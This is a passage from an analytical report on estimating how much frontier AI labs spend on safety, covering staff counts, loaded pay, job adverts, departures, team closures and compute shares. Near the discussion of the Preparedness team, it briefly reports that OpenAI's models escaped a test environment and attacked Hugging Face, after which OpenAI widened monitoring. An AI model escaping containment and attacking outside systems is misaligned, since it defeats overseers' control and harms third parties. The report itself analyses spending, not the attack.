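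Applying the formula to each group separately helps a little. It gives about 99 people who publish and 53 who rarely do, or 152 in total. The estimate of 53 is nearly useless because it comes from 13 names with no overlap.

Some mistakes push the result up instead. If the estimator misses 5 of the 40 people who are on both lists, the formula gives 136 rather than 120. Former employees who are still on one list also raise the result, as do lists that cover different teams, such as papers on interpretability and a web page about policy staff. But when both lists favour researchers with a public profile, the bias towards a low answer will usually be larger, so the result is best read as a minimum.

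An insider can check the list's coverage better than a second list can. If someone on the evaluations team says it has 15 members and the estimator has found 6, the list contains 40% of that team. Doing this for one team that publishes often and one that rarely does would show how much coverage varies.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of a frontier lab's safety staff. Producing one would take a few days of matching names, and even a biased estimate would improve on a count that doesn't adjust for the people it misses.

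### What a year of a researcher's time costs

Anthropic's staff costs came to $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These costs cover wages, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and stock. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the total at $107,000 per worker per month, or about $1.28 million a year. Stock accounted for $1.1 billion, according to DoNews' November 2026 report on Anthropic's staff costs, which leaves about $600 million for everything else.

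Kabir's figure is probably too low, because the company was growing quickly and many of the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September had not worked the whole quarter. If headcount rose steadily from 2,000 in early February, the average for the quarter was about 4,700. The cost per person then rises to about $1.46 million a year, made up of $945,000 in stock and $515,000 in cash pay, benefits and taxes.

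Costs per person seem to have been higher still earlier in the year. EconoTimes reports personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had far fewer employees. An average of 3,000 employees, which is a guess between the February and September figures, would put the annual cost at $2.1 million per person. A large one-off stock charge might explain the difference, so neither period alone is a reliable guide to a normal year.

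These are averages over the whole company. Researchers probably earn more than recruiters and office staff, but a few founders and senior people with very large stock grants can raise the average far above a typical employee's pay.

OpenAI's leaked accounts allow a rough comparison. They show research and development spending of $8.59 billion in 2025 after payments to Microsoft, or about $1.9 million for each of its 4,500 employees. As an estimate of pay, this is inflated by spending that didn't go to staff and lowered by counting employees who weren't researchers. Still, it makes a loaded cost of $1 million to $2 million per person plausible for OpenAI too.

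The personnel figures leave out overhead such as offices, laptops and administrative support, so the estimator has to add it. They also leave out the cost of researchers' use of AI models, which is no longer small. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites a statement in the S-1 that Anthropic's internal use of its Claude models, valued at list prices, overtook its monthly staff costs excluding stock in April 2026. Anthropic does not pay its own list prices, so the real cost is lower. This cost belongs under compute in the spending identity, so adding it to loaded cost as well would count it twice.

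### Stock at grant and at today's price

About two-thirds of Anthropic's staff costs are stock, so how an estimator values that stock can affect the loaded cost more than everything else in it. US accounting rules generally require a company to value an employee's shares on the day it grants them and spread that value over the years in which the employee earns them. The recorded expense stays the same even if the share price later rises tenfold.

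Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic in September 2025 with $2 million of stock, earned in equal parts over four years. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports that investors valued the company at $183 billion that month and at $380 billion by February 2026. Kabir mentions a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion when the company goes public. The table adds $590,000 a year for cash pay, benefits, taxes and overhead.

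| Company valuation used | Stock earned per year | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $183 billion, at grant | $0.50 million | $1.1 million |
| $380 billion, February 2026 | $1.04 million | $1.6 million |
| $1.5 trillion, possible listing | $4.10 million | $4.7 million |

The table somewhat exaggerates the rise. A company that raises money issues new shares, so its share price rises by less than its total value. Even so, the same employee can cost $1 million a year or more than $4 million, depending on the valuation date.

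Stock's value at grant is the right choice for calculating a safety share, because research and development spending in the accounts uses it too. Valuing safety researchers' stock at today's price and dividing by a total that values everyone's stock at grant will make the share much too high.

Today's price is more useful to a university or government institute that wants to hire people away from a lab, because the grant's value at that price is roughly what a researcher would give up by leaving. For someone who joins today, the two values are the same at first because the lab uses the current price to set the size of the grant.

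Stock given to staff counts as spending even though no cash leaves the company, because Anthropic could have sold those shares to investors and spent the proceeds on something else. Leaving stock out would cut the average cost per person by nearly two-thirds and greatly understate what labs spend on staff.

The gap should be smaller at Google DeepMind, where staff receive shares in Alphabet, a listed company whose value has not multiplied in a single year as Anthropic's has. Some private companies grant stock that employees receive only if the company is sold or listed. Accountants usually record no expense for these grants until that happens, and can then record several years' worth in a single quarter. If a lab has made many such grants, its staff costs will look too low before a listing and far too high just after it.

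### A low and a high loaded cost

The estimates below use stock at grant value and Anthropic's third-quarter costs. The low estimate divides those costs by the full 5,300 employees and assumes that a typical safety researcher receives half the average amount of stock. The central one uses the average headcount of about 4,700. The high one assumes that safety researchers cost 50% more than the average employee. Both adjustments for researchers and the amounts for overhead are guesses.

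| Thousands of dollars per FTE per year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pay, benefits and payroll taxes | 450 | 515 | 770 |
| Stock at grant value | 415 | 945 | 1,415 |
| Overhead | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 1,535 | 2,285 |

Multiplying the two counts by these costs, rounded to $0.9 million, $1.5 million and $2.3 million, gives the following amounts. Using Anthropic's pay for the other labs adds an error of unknown size, probably largest for Google DeepMind.

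| Millions of dollars per year | Low cost | Central cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 85 FTE at three labs | 77 | 128 | 196 |
| Olson, 373 people at four labs | 336 | 560 | 858 |

The highest amount is about eleven times the lowest. Differences in pay account for a factor of about two and a half, and the choice of headcount accounts for a factor of more than four, although the fourth lab in Olson's count adds only two or three people. Finding out who the 200 people at OpenAI are is therefore a better use of an estimator's time than refining the pay figures.

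At the central estimate of cost per person, those 200 people would cost OpenAI about $300 million a year. That is 1.6% of its 2025 research and development spending, although they make up 4.4% of its staff. The share of spending is lower mainly because research and development spending includes compute, while the $300 million covers only staff.

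## Use hiring and departures to follow change

A headcount such as Olson's 373 is a stock, the number of people in post at one time. Hires and departures are flows, the number of people who arrive or leave in a month or a year. A lab's safety staff at the end of a year equals the staff at the start, plus hires and transfers in, minus departures and transfers out.

Job adverts are evidence about hiring rather than team size. A lab with 300 safety researchers may advertise nothing, while a lab building its first safety team may have 20 adverts open and no one on it yet. Adverts alone also don't show whether a team is growing. If a lab has 100 safety staff and hires three more each month, it will have 124 after a year if one person leaves each month, but 88 if four do. Its careers page could look the same in both cases.

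### Slow hiring looks like heavy hiring

The number of adverts on a careers page also depends on how long each one stays there:

vacancies open at one time = hires per month × months a post stays open

Suppose a lab hires 100 people a month, two of them for safety, and most posts stay open for two months.

| | Safety adverts open | Other adverts open | Safety share of adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety posts take two months to fill | 2 × 2 = 4 | 98 × 2 = 196 | 2.0% |
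| Safety posts take six months to fill | 2 × 6 = 12 | 98 × 2 = 196 | 5.8% |

The lab hires the same people in both rows, but tripling the time to fill a safety post triples the number of safety adverts. Safety's share of adverts rises almost as much. Long searches are plausible for safety posts, since few people have experience in fields such as interpretability. Counting adverts can therefore overstate safety hiring at a lab that struggles to fill its safety posts.

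The formula assumes steady hiring and one hire per advert. When a lab suddenly plans to hire more people, the number of adverts rises before anyone starts work. A post can also be empty long before the lab advertises it. Fortune (2025) reported in late December that OpenAI was looking for a "head of preparedness", at $555,000 a year plus equity, to reduce harms from its technology. The previous head had moved to other work that spring.

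### Building a series of adverts

The estimator should save the full text of every advert on fixed dates, weekly if possible. A monthly copy misses about half of the adverts that stay up for only two weeks. If safety jobs take longer to fill than others, most of the missing adverts will be for other jobs, which again inflates safety's share.

Each advert then needs a category, which the job description indicates better than the title. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI development jobs by the specialised skills they require and whether they contribute directly to technical development. Descriptions are fairly informative because companies have to reveal what skills they need to attract the right people, as Epoch AI argued in a study of more than 1,600 adverts at six Chinese AI companies.

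The estimator should classify the job rather than the team, as an OpenAI advert for a researcher on frontier risk mitigations shows. The advert describes a team that measures what models can do, keeps safeguards and security on track, and sets targets under the company's safety rules. The narrow definition includes the first task but not all of the others. The researcher would develop new mitigations, so whether the job counts depends on whether those are alignment methods or misuse filters.

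Reposts need removing, because the same text listed in three cities is usually one vacancy, and so is an advert that disappears and returns a fortnight later under a new reference number. Counting the adverts that appear each month, instead of all those open, also stops slow hiring from distorting the share. In the example above, two new safety adverts and 98 others appear every month, however long they stay up.

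The hardest correction is for adverts that cover several posts. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) warn that a single "Research Engineer" listing might produce one hire, ten or none. An estimator can use LinkedIn to check the number of hires per advert. If a lab posted 12 safety adverts in a year and LinkedIn profiles show that 30 people joined its safety teams in that time, each advert produced about 2.5 hires on average. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher because some recruits have no profile.

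### Three counts of lab adverts

Denain and Hutcheson collected job adverts from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's adverts and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research jobs made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The study has no safety category, so it gives no safety share.

A low or falling share of research adverts may only mean that a company is hiring more people for other work, such as sales. OpenAI's 21 adverts for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 adverts altogether and about 50 for research. If OpenAI had the same 50 research adverts but half as many others, research would make up about 13% of the total.

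The undated newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its safety category includes AI safety, security engineering, and trust and safety (work against misuse of a product), while its research category includes alignment and interpretability. The safety category therefore fits neither the narrow definition nor the broad one.

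The post says that OpenAI's alignment team was not advertising jobs, and treats this as corroborating OpenAI's closure of two safety teams in 2024. This inference is weak because the alignment team may have been full or hiring privately, which the post itself gives as possible explanations for why OpenAI had so few research adverts.

An estimator who sorts adverts with a model should also read a sample by hand. The post sorted its adverts with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found hardware and chip jobs only at DeepMind. But it also mentions OpenAI adverts for camera engineers, and Denain and Hutcheson found OpenAI's 21 chip jobs in March.

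*What frontier AI labs are actually building* is the only source that reports a separate number for safety and alignment jobs. This anonymous website collected 3,156 job adverts from 25 companies in May 2026. The totals below are calculated from its percentages.

| | Safety and alignment adverts | Trust and safety adverts | All adverts, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 (4%) | 48 (11%) | 430 |
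| Google DeepMind | 6 (9%) | not given | 67 |
| OpenAI | not given | 58 (9%) | 670 |

This is weak evidence because the site does not explain how it separated the categories or handled reposts. It also combines 25 legal and compliance jobs with Anthropic's two safety categories and reports that the group makes up 21% of the company's hiring. Under the narrow definition, that figure is about five times too high to use as the safety share.

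Safety jobs make up twice as large a share of DeepMind's job adverts as of Anthropic's, although DeepMind has a third as many safety adverts. This is probably mainly because Google's existing sales staff sell DeepMind's models, so DeepMind itself advertises almost no sales jobs. Comparing safety adverts with research adverts would avoid this problem.

Correcting for slow hiring would also shrink Anthropic's 4%. If its safety posts take three times as long to fill as its other posts, safety accounts for about 1.4% of its hires. If each safety advert also produces three times as many hires as other adverts, the share returns to about 4%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the two kinds of post actually compare in time to fill or in hires per advert.

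### Departures

The best-known departures of safety staff from a lab happened at OpenAI in 2024. The two leaders of its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI more capable than humans, resigned in May, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told Goldman that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. He added that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

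Kokotajlo's count leaves out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. At the central loaded cost of $1.5 million per person per year, the 14 people lost would have cost about $21 million a year, or 0.3% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024. Their departure would therefore barely show in the accounts, even though it may have mattered a great deal for the research.

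Lists of departures are also one-sided. Journalists report the exit of a well-known safety leader but rarely the arrival of a junior evaluator. Some turnover is normal too. A hypothetical lab with 200 safety staff and 15% annual turnover would lose 30 people a year even if its safety budget stayed constant.

A fairer test is whether safety staff leave at a higher rate than their colleagues. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams left in the summer of 2026. But the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Sam Altman's deputy left at about the same time. One of Axios' sources called the wider departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The safety exits could still have separate causes, but the list of departures alone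 does not show that OpenAI singled out safety.

The reason for a departure also matters. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the researchers say their dismissal will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. That would be a serious problem but not a budget cut, and OpenAI could fill all three posts at the same pay.

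According to Fortune (2026), a cofounder who led both research and safety left xAI in February 2026, and another cofounder and at least six researchers left within a few weeks. Because he had both jobs, his exit reveals little about safety in particular. *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, published by The Decoder, quotes a former employee as saying, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." This remark is more informative, though it describes the level of safety work rather than a change in it. It roughly agrees with Mentat's figure of two or three safety staff. Elon Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work.

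### When a lab closes a safety team

OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In a second news report, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, an OpenAI spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work, but could not say where. The team's job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so an estimator using the narrow definition might never have counted it. Even if all seven had stopped working on safety, OpenAI would have saved about $10 million a year, roughly 0.05% of its 2025 research and development spending.

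In July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader. A new reporting line costs nothing in itself, but it could make moving staff or compute from safety to product research easier later. It could equally give safety staff more influence over how the company trains its models.

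The hardest case is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, finds that the two accounts agree on the working arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI added that these senior staff all reported to its head of safety. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the arrangement still counts as a team.

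Both sides' accounts are compatible with unchanged spending, but also with a slow decline if people in mixed teams gradually take on more product work. An outsider could test this by listing the team's members before the change and checking six months later who still works on safety. New adverts for the same work would suggest that the company still pays for it.

Rough arithmetic shows how much the closure of a safety team should change an estimate. Suppose a lab has a one-in-five chance of cutting safety spending in any half-year, and is twice as likely to close a safety team if it makes a cut. News of a closure then raises the chance of a cut to one in three. If the estimator later confirms that all the staff moved to similar work, and such a move is three times as likely without a cut, the chance falls to one in seven. A spokesperson's assurance should count for much less than confirmation,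 because a company would probably give it whether or not it had cut spending.

Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's safety costs rose that summer. Its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI responded by monitoring its models more widely during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. (This figure is unrelated to the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised the superalignment team in 2023.) If the monitored inference cost a hypothetical $500 million a year, monitoring would add $100 million, about the annual pay of 67 researchers. OpenAI's safety spending under the broad definition may well have grown in the same weeks that the Preparedness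 team reportedly closed, regardless of how its spending on narrow safety research changed.

### From a change in staff to a change in spending

Suppose an estimator starts the year with a count of 98 safety FTE at a lab, then finds 12 new safety adverts and 10 departures. If each advert produced between one and four hires, and up to 10 more people left unnoticed, the net change is between a loss of 8 and a gain of 38. At $1.5 million per person, the change in annual staff costs is between −$12 million and +$57 million, so the estimator can't tell whether costs rose or fell.

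Checking LinkedIn might narrow the range to two or three hires per advert. The net change would then be a gain of 4 to 26 people, which is enough to conclude that the team grew, and the dates of the adverts would show roughly when. But hires and departures cannot correct the starting figure, so if the original count missed half the staff, the new total will be too low as well. They also don't measure compute, which a lab can double for its safety researchers without hiring anyone.

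## Estimate the compute that goes to safety

Headcount is a poor guide to how much compute a safety team uses. A team of ten that reads transcripts of a model's answers may need only a handful of chips, while a team of the same size that trains models to test a new alignment method may need thousands. The chips can also cost far more than the staff. Outsiders cannot see how a lab divides its compute because alignment and capabilities experiments run on the same hardware in the same data centres.

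Compute also limits what researchers can achieve. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. The exponents describe AI research in general and may not fit safety research, but if a lab hires more safety researchers without giving them more compute, its progress on safety will probably rise by a smaller percentage than its headcount.

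The compute term of the spending identity is itself a product of three numbers:

safety compute spending = total compute spending × share used for R&D × safety share of R&D compute

Outsiders can estimate the first two from power capacity, cloud bills and company accounts. Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published a measurement of the third, in September 2026.

### Total compute spending

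Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much hardware each lab had at the end of 2025. Labs use many kinds of chip, so it converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

| | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
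| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo about its rival, and Amazon's campus in Indiana |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Its two data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under 2 million | Google's chip stock, and its statement that about half goes to its cloud business |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that capacity, using Nvidia's hardware specifications and an assumed mix of old and new chips.

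OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion for 2025 provides a check on the power figure. OpenAI started that year with about 400,000 H100-equivalents, so if it added them steadily, it averaged about 1.05 million. Over 8,760 hours, that is 9.2 billion chip-hours, which puts the bill at $1.74 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a similar chip, so the power figure and the bill are compatible.

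The same two kinds of evidence give different results for Anthropic. The OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, over 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. The bill covers the whole year, while the capacity figure describes only the last day, so the capacity figure will look larger at any fast-growing company. The bill is therefore the better basis for estimating last year's spending.

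Press reports of compute bills have so far been close to the figures later disclosed. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited a report that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Anthropic's S-1 later gave $8.945 billion for the two quarters together, within 1% of the reported total.

Google DeepMind has no separate compute bill, so an outsider can only estimate its spending by multiplying its chips by a price. Two million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's $1.74 an hour would cost about $30 billion a year. Google's real cost is probably well below that, because it designs many of its own chips and owns its data centres. The two million is also a guess about how Google divides its hardware. The $30 billion estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

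These totals mostly leave out the compute that cloud companies use to sell a lab's models on their own platforms. Epoch AI thinks including it would raise OpenAI's and Anthropic's chip totals by about 25% each. The omission hardly matters for safety research, because that hardware serves customers, but it matters more under the broad definition, since some of those chips may be running safeguard classifiers.

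### The share used for R&D

Company accounts give the best estimates of how much compute goes to R&D. The table shows R&D compute as a share of all compute. For every company except OpenAI, the figures come from the cost breakdowns at the start of the report.

| | R&D share of compute spending |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (projection) | 60% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 59–66% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 79% |
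| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 95% |

The range for OpenAI starts from the $10.59 billion of research spending that went to Microsoft. Dividing it by the reported $16 billion cloud bill gives 66%. Dividing it by the sum of the $10.59 billion and OpenAI's whole cost of revenue gives 59%, which is probably a little low because cost of revenue includes things other than compute. Both figures treat the payments to Microsoft as OpenAI's entire R&D compute.

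The two Chinese companies have higher shares because they have few customers relative to their research, so their figures are a poor guide to a lab with hundreds of millions of users. For a frontier lab without usable financial accounts, 60% to 75% is a reasonable starting range.

There is another route to R&D compute, which starts from the models a lab has released. An estimator works out how many calculations the final training runs needed, converts them into dollars, and scales up for all the other research. Denain and Wu use this formula for the conversion:

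cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a lab's final runs in one year took 10²⁶ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation, the runs would take 112 million chip-hours and cost $225 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training, as well as the price range above, so the cost could be from $120 million to $562 million.

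Final runs made up 12.3% of R&D compute at Z.ai, the middle value of the three companies in that study. Dividing $225 million by 12.3% gives $1.8 billion of R&D compute. The estimate falls to $0.5 billion with the lowest cost and MiniMax's 22.6%, and rises to $5.9 billion, eleven times as much, with the highest cost and OpenAI's 9.6%. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so Denain and Wu draw them at random 50,000 times instead of combining the extremes.

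The scaling step is also uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and the 90% interval for that model's cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share drops from 22.6% to 12.2%. Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty because it uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5% to 20% in the article but 1% to 10% in the appendix, and halving the assumed utilisation doubles the estimated cost.

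Timing can also distort the result, since a lab pays for a model months before releasing it. To correct for this, Denain and Wu compare each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later. Even then, this method is a last resort for labs such as Google DeepMind, whose accounts contain no better data.

### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own AI development, including how it divides its compute. The company chose compute partly because it is one of the easiest research inputs to verify, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety research.

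凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, adds that Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative. It excludes work that improved both safety and capabilities, as well as the separate pool of compute that runs safeguard classifiers. The figure therefore fits the narrow definition of safety spending, and underestimates even that if some alignment research also makes models more capable.

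Anthropic seems to have sorted the work automatically. According to 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, an outside check would need the category definitions and a rerun of the sorting program on a random sample of the work. Without the definitions, an outsider cannot tell how Anthropic treated borderline cases such as dangerous-capability evaluations.

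Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. 凤凰网 and 박정환 both describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research, which AI largely carries out itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-led research made up 12% of all R&D compute.

The first reading is more likely. Both accounts that give it appeared within a day of Anthropic's post and describe the measurements in detail, while the EconoTimes article is a few paragraphs long and came out five weeks later. This is still a judgement about how careful the reporters were, so Anthropic's exact wording is a safer basis for any calculation that uses the 12%.

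If the first reading is right, safety takes a larger share of the compute for AI-led research (12%) than of all R&D compute (6%). Suppose AI-led research used a quarter of Anthropic's R&D compute. Safety work within it would use 12% of 25%, or 3% of all R&D compute. The other 3% would come from the remaining three-quarters, where safety's share would be 4%. The first reading also implies that AI-led research used at most half of R&D compute, because 12% of anything larger would exceed the 6% total.

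The 12% should not replace the 6% in an estimate of safety spending, because it applies to only part of the R&D compute under the first reading and is not a safety share under the second.

The 6% also doesn't show how much work goes into safety overall. 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Greater efficiency in safety research would also lower the share. If safety researchers learned to run the same experiments on half the chips, and nothing else changed, it would drop from 6% to 3.1%.

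A single week cannot show a trend, and it may not be typical of its month. Suppose a large training job used 30% of the lab's R&D chips that week. If the job had ended a few days earlier and those chips had gone to customers, the same safety work would have been 8.6% of R&D compute. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if labs agree to slow down AI development, so later figures may reflect such an agreement as well as the company's own priorities.

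### A dollar estimate for Anthropic

Multiplying the three terms gives a first estimate for the first half of 2026. EconoTimes reports compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for those six months. Gan calculates that at least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. With Anthropic's 6%:

$8.945 billion × 73% × 6% ≈ $0.39 billion

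This works only if Gan's lab is Anthropic and the 73% refers to the same total. Gan's introduction does not name the lab, although the paper elsewhere quotes Anthropic's filing on how the company uses its compute.

Anthropic's reported costs give a figure very close to Gan's. The company spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the half-year and $3.152 billion on all its staff. If all staff pay counted as research spending, $6.59 billion of the research spending would be left for other things, mainly compute. That is 73.7% of $8.945 billion. Some staff work in sales and administration, so the true amount left for compute should be higher, which would explain why Gan writes "at least". The match makes it very likely that both figures describe Anthropic and the same total, though it could be a coincidence.

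The 73% figure is a good estimate but not a strict minimum, because research spending also includes costs such as purchased data and contractors' fees, which leave less for compute.

If Anthropic spent $0.39 billion on compute for safety research in the half-year, that would be 6% of its R&D compute spending, 4.4% of all its compute spending, and 4% of its total R&D expense.

Several errors could make the estimate too high or too low. The error sizes below are based on the assumed values in the second column.

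| Source of error | Assumption | Change to $0.39 billion |
|---|---|---|
| More than 73% went to R&D | 90% did | +$0.09 billion |
| The 73% includes free users and AI use by non-research staff | They took 10% of all compute | −$0.05 billion |
| The week in July was not typical of January to June | The half-year average was 4% or 8% | −$0.13 billion or +$0.13 billion |
| Mixed-purpose work counts as capabilities | It took a tenth of R&D compute, and a quarter of it should count | +$0.16 billion |
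| Safeguard classifiers are left out | They took 4% of all compute | +$0.36 billion |

The first three rows apply to the narrow definition. Their less favourable values combine to give $0.23 billion, and their more favourable values give $0.64 billion. The last two rows apply mainly to the broad definition. The 4% for classifiers comes from the illustrative disclosure by Dean and Larsen and is not a measurement of any lab.

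The week in July is especially suspect because it falls outside the half-year, and Anthropic was growing so fast that its mix of work may have changed between February and July. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which customers share with the company's researchers and other staff. If so, managers can move chips between safety and training runs without buying or selling anything.

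Another problem is that the 6% may be a share of chip-hours or of calculations, whereas the $8.945 billion is in dollars. If safety researchers mostly use older and cheaper chips, a share of chip-hours overstates the cost of their compute. A share of calculations could understate it, because small experiments use chips less efficiently than large training runs. Denain and Wu point out that, for this reason, two activities that cost the same can involve quite different amounts of computation.

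Doubling the half-year estimate gives about $0.8 billion a year, but that figure would be out of date by the summer. If compute spending reached $6 billion in the second quarter, as the press reported, applying the same shares gives $0.26 billion for that quarter, or an annual rate of just over $1 billion.

Even the half-year figure is much larger than any plausible total for safety researchers' pay. The counts in Olson's column and Mentat's commentary leave about 170 safety staff for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. If all 170 had worked at Anthropic, six months of their time would have cost about $128 million at the central loaded cost of $1.5 million a year, and their compute would have cost three times as much. The comparison is rough because Olson's count and Anthropic's compute figure may define safety differently, but a different definition would have to triple the staff count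 to reverse the result.

### Applying the share to other labs

Anthropic's 6% may not apply to other labs. OpenAI's R&D compute came to $10.59 billion in 2025, so a 6% safety share would imply about $635 million of safety compute and a 2% share $212 million. OpenAI's published accounts contain no evidence for one share over the other.

Anthropic is probably not typical of frontier labs. It presents itself as a safety-focused company, and a lab that devotes a high share of its compute to safety has more reason to publish that share than a lab with a low one. The 6% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for other labs.

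xAI shows how badly the borrowed share can fail. Renting 650,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's price would cost about $10 billion a year. If 60% of that went to R&D and 6% of the R&D compute went to safety, xAI would be spending about $360 million a year on safety compute. Mentat puts its safety staff at two or three people, who would each have at least $120 million of compute to use. Either the count misses nearly everyone or, much more plausibly, the share is far below 6%.

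The same division is worth doing for any lab because it can catch an impossible estimate before publication. It is also a reason to use Anthropic's 6% as a high case for labs with large safety teams, and to scale it down for labs with far fewer safety staff relative to their research. For OpenAI, a range of 1% to 6% would give $106 million to $635 million.

### Count researchers' use of AI once

Researchers now use large amounts of AI in their work, such as agents that write code and run experiments. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 230 working days, that comes to $552,000 a year, more than a third of the central estimate of loaded cost, $1.5 million.

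That would be $110 million a year for the roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI. Like Anthropic's internal use of Claude, it belongs under compute rather than pay.

Whether the compute term already includes internal AI use depends on how the estimator calculated the total. A total based on a company's research and development expense should include researchers' use of AI. A total scaled up from training runs includes it only to the extent that the companies the scaling factor was based on used AI in the same way. Denain and Wu's factor for OpenAI dates from 2024, when researchers used much less AI, so a total that relies on it probably omits some internal use, which the estimator should add to the compute term.

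Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how far list prices exceed the real cost. On Gan's figure, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending served paying customers in the first half of 2026, or about $2.4 billion. Anthropic's revenue in those months was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes, so it spent about 15 cents on compute for customers per dollar of revenue. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, $552,000 of AI at list prices would cost the company about $82,000. OpenAI's ratio may be quite different, but the true cost is very unlikely to be near the list price.

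The list price can still be a reasonable measure of what a lab gives up for safety. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it had. If a lab could have sold the same chip-hours to customers, giving them to a researcher loses it roughly the list price in revenue. But that lost revenue should not be added to salaries and cloud bills, which are what the lab pays.

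OpenAI's figure is also a median, but estimating the total requires the mean. If nine researchers each use $2,400 of AI a day and the tenth runs a large team of agents for $24,000, the median is $2,400 but the mean is $4,560. Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would miss nearly half of the use. Safety researchers may also use more or less AI than their colleagues. If the 12% at Anthropic is safety's share of AI-led research, safety researchers there use more AI relative to their other compute than their colleagues do, but this isn't evidence about OpenAI.

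## Measure the safety share of published research

Some labs, unlike Anthropic, do not disclose what share of their R&D compute goes to safety. For these labs, an estimator can count what fraction of their published research is about safety and use that as a proxy. The research is free to read and goes back years, and anyone can repeat the count. But labs choose what to publish, and they have commercial reasons to withhold research that improves their models.

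The estimator chooses a set of publications, credits each one to a lab, sorts it as safety or not, decides how much it should weigh, and then divides:

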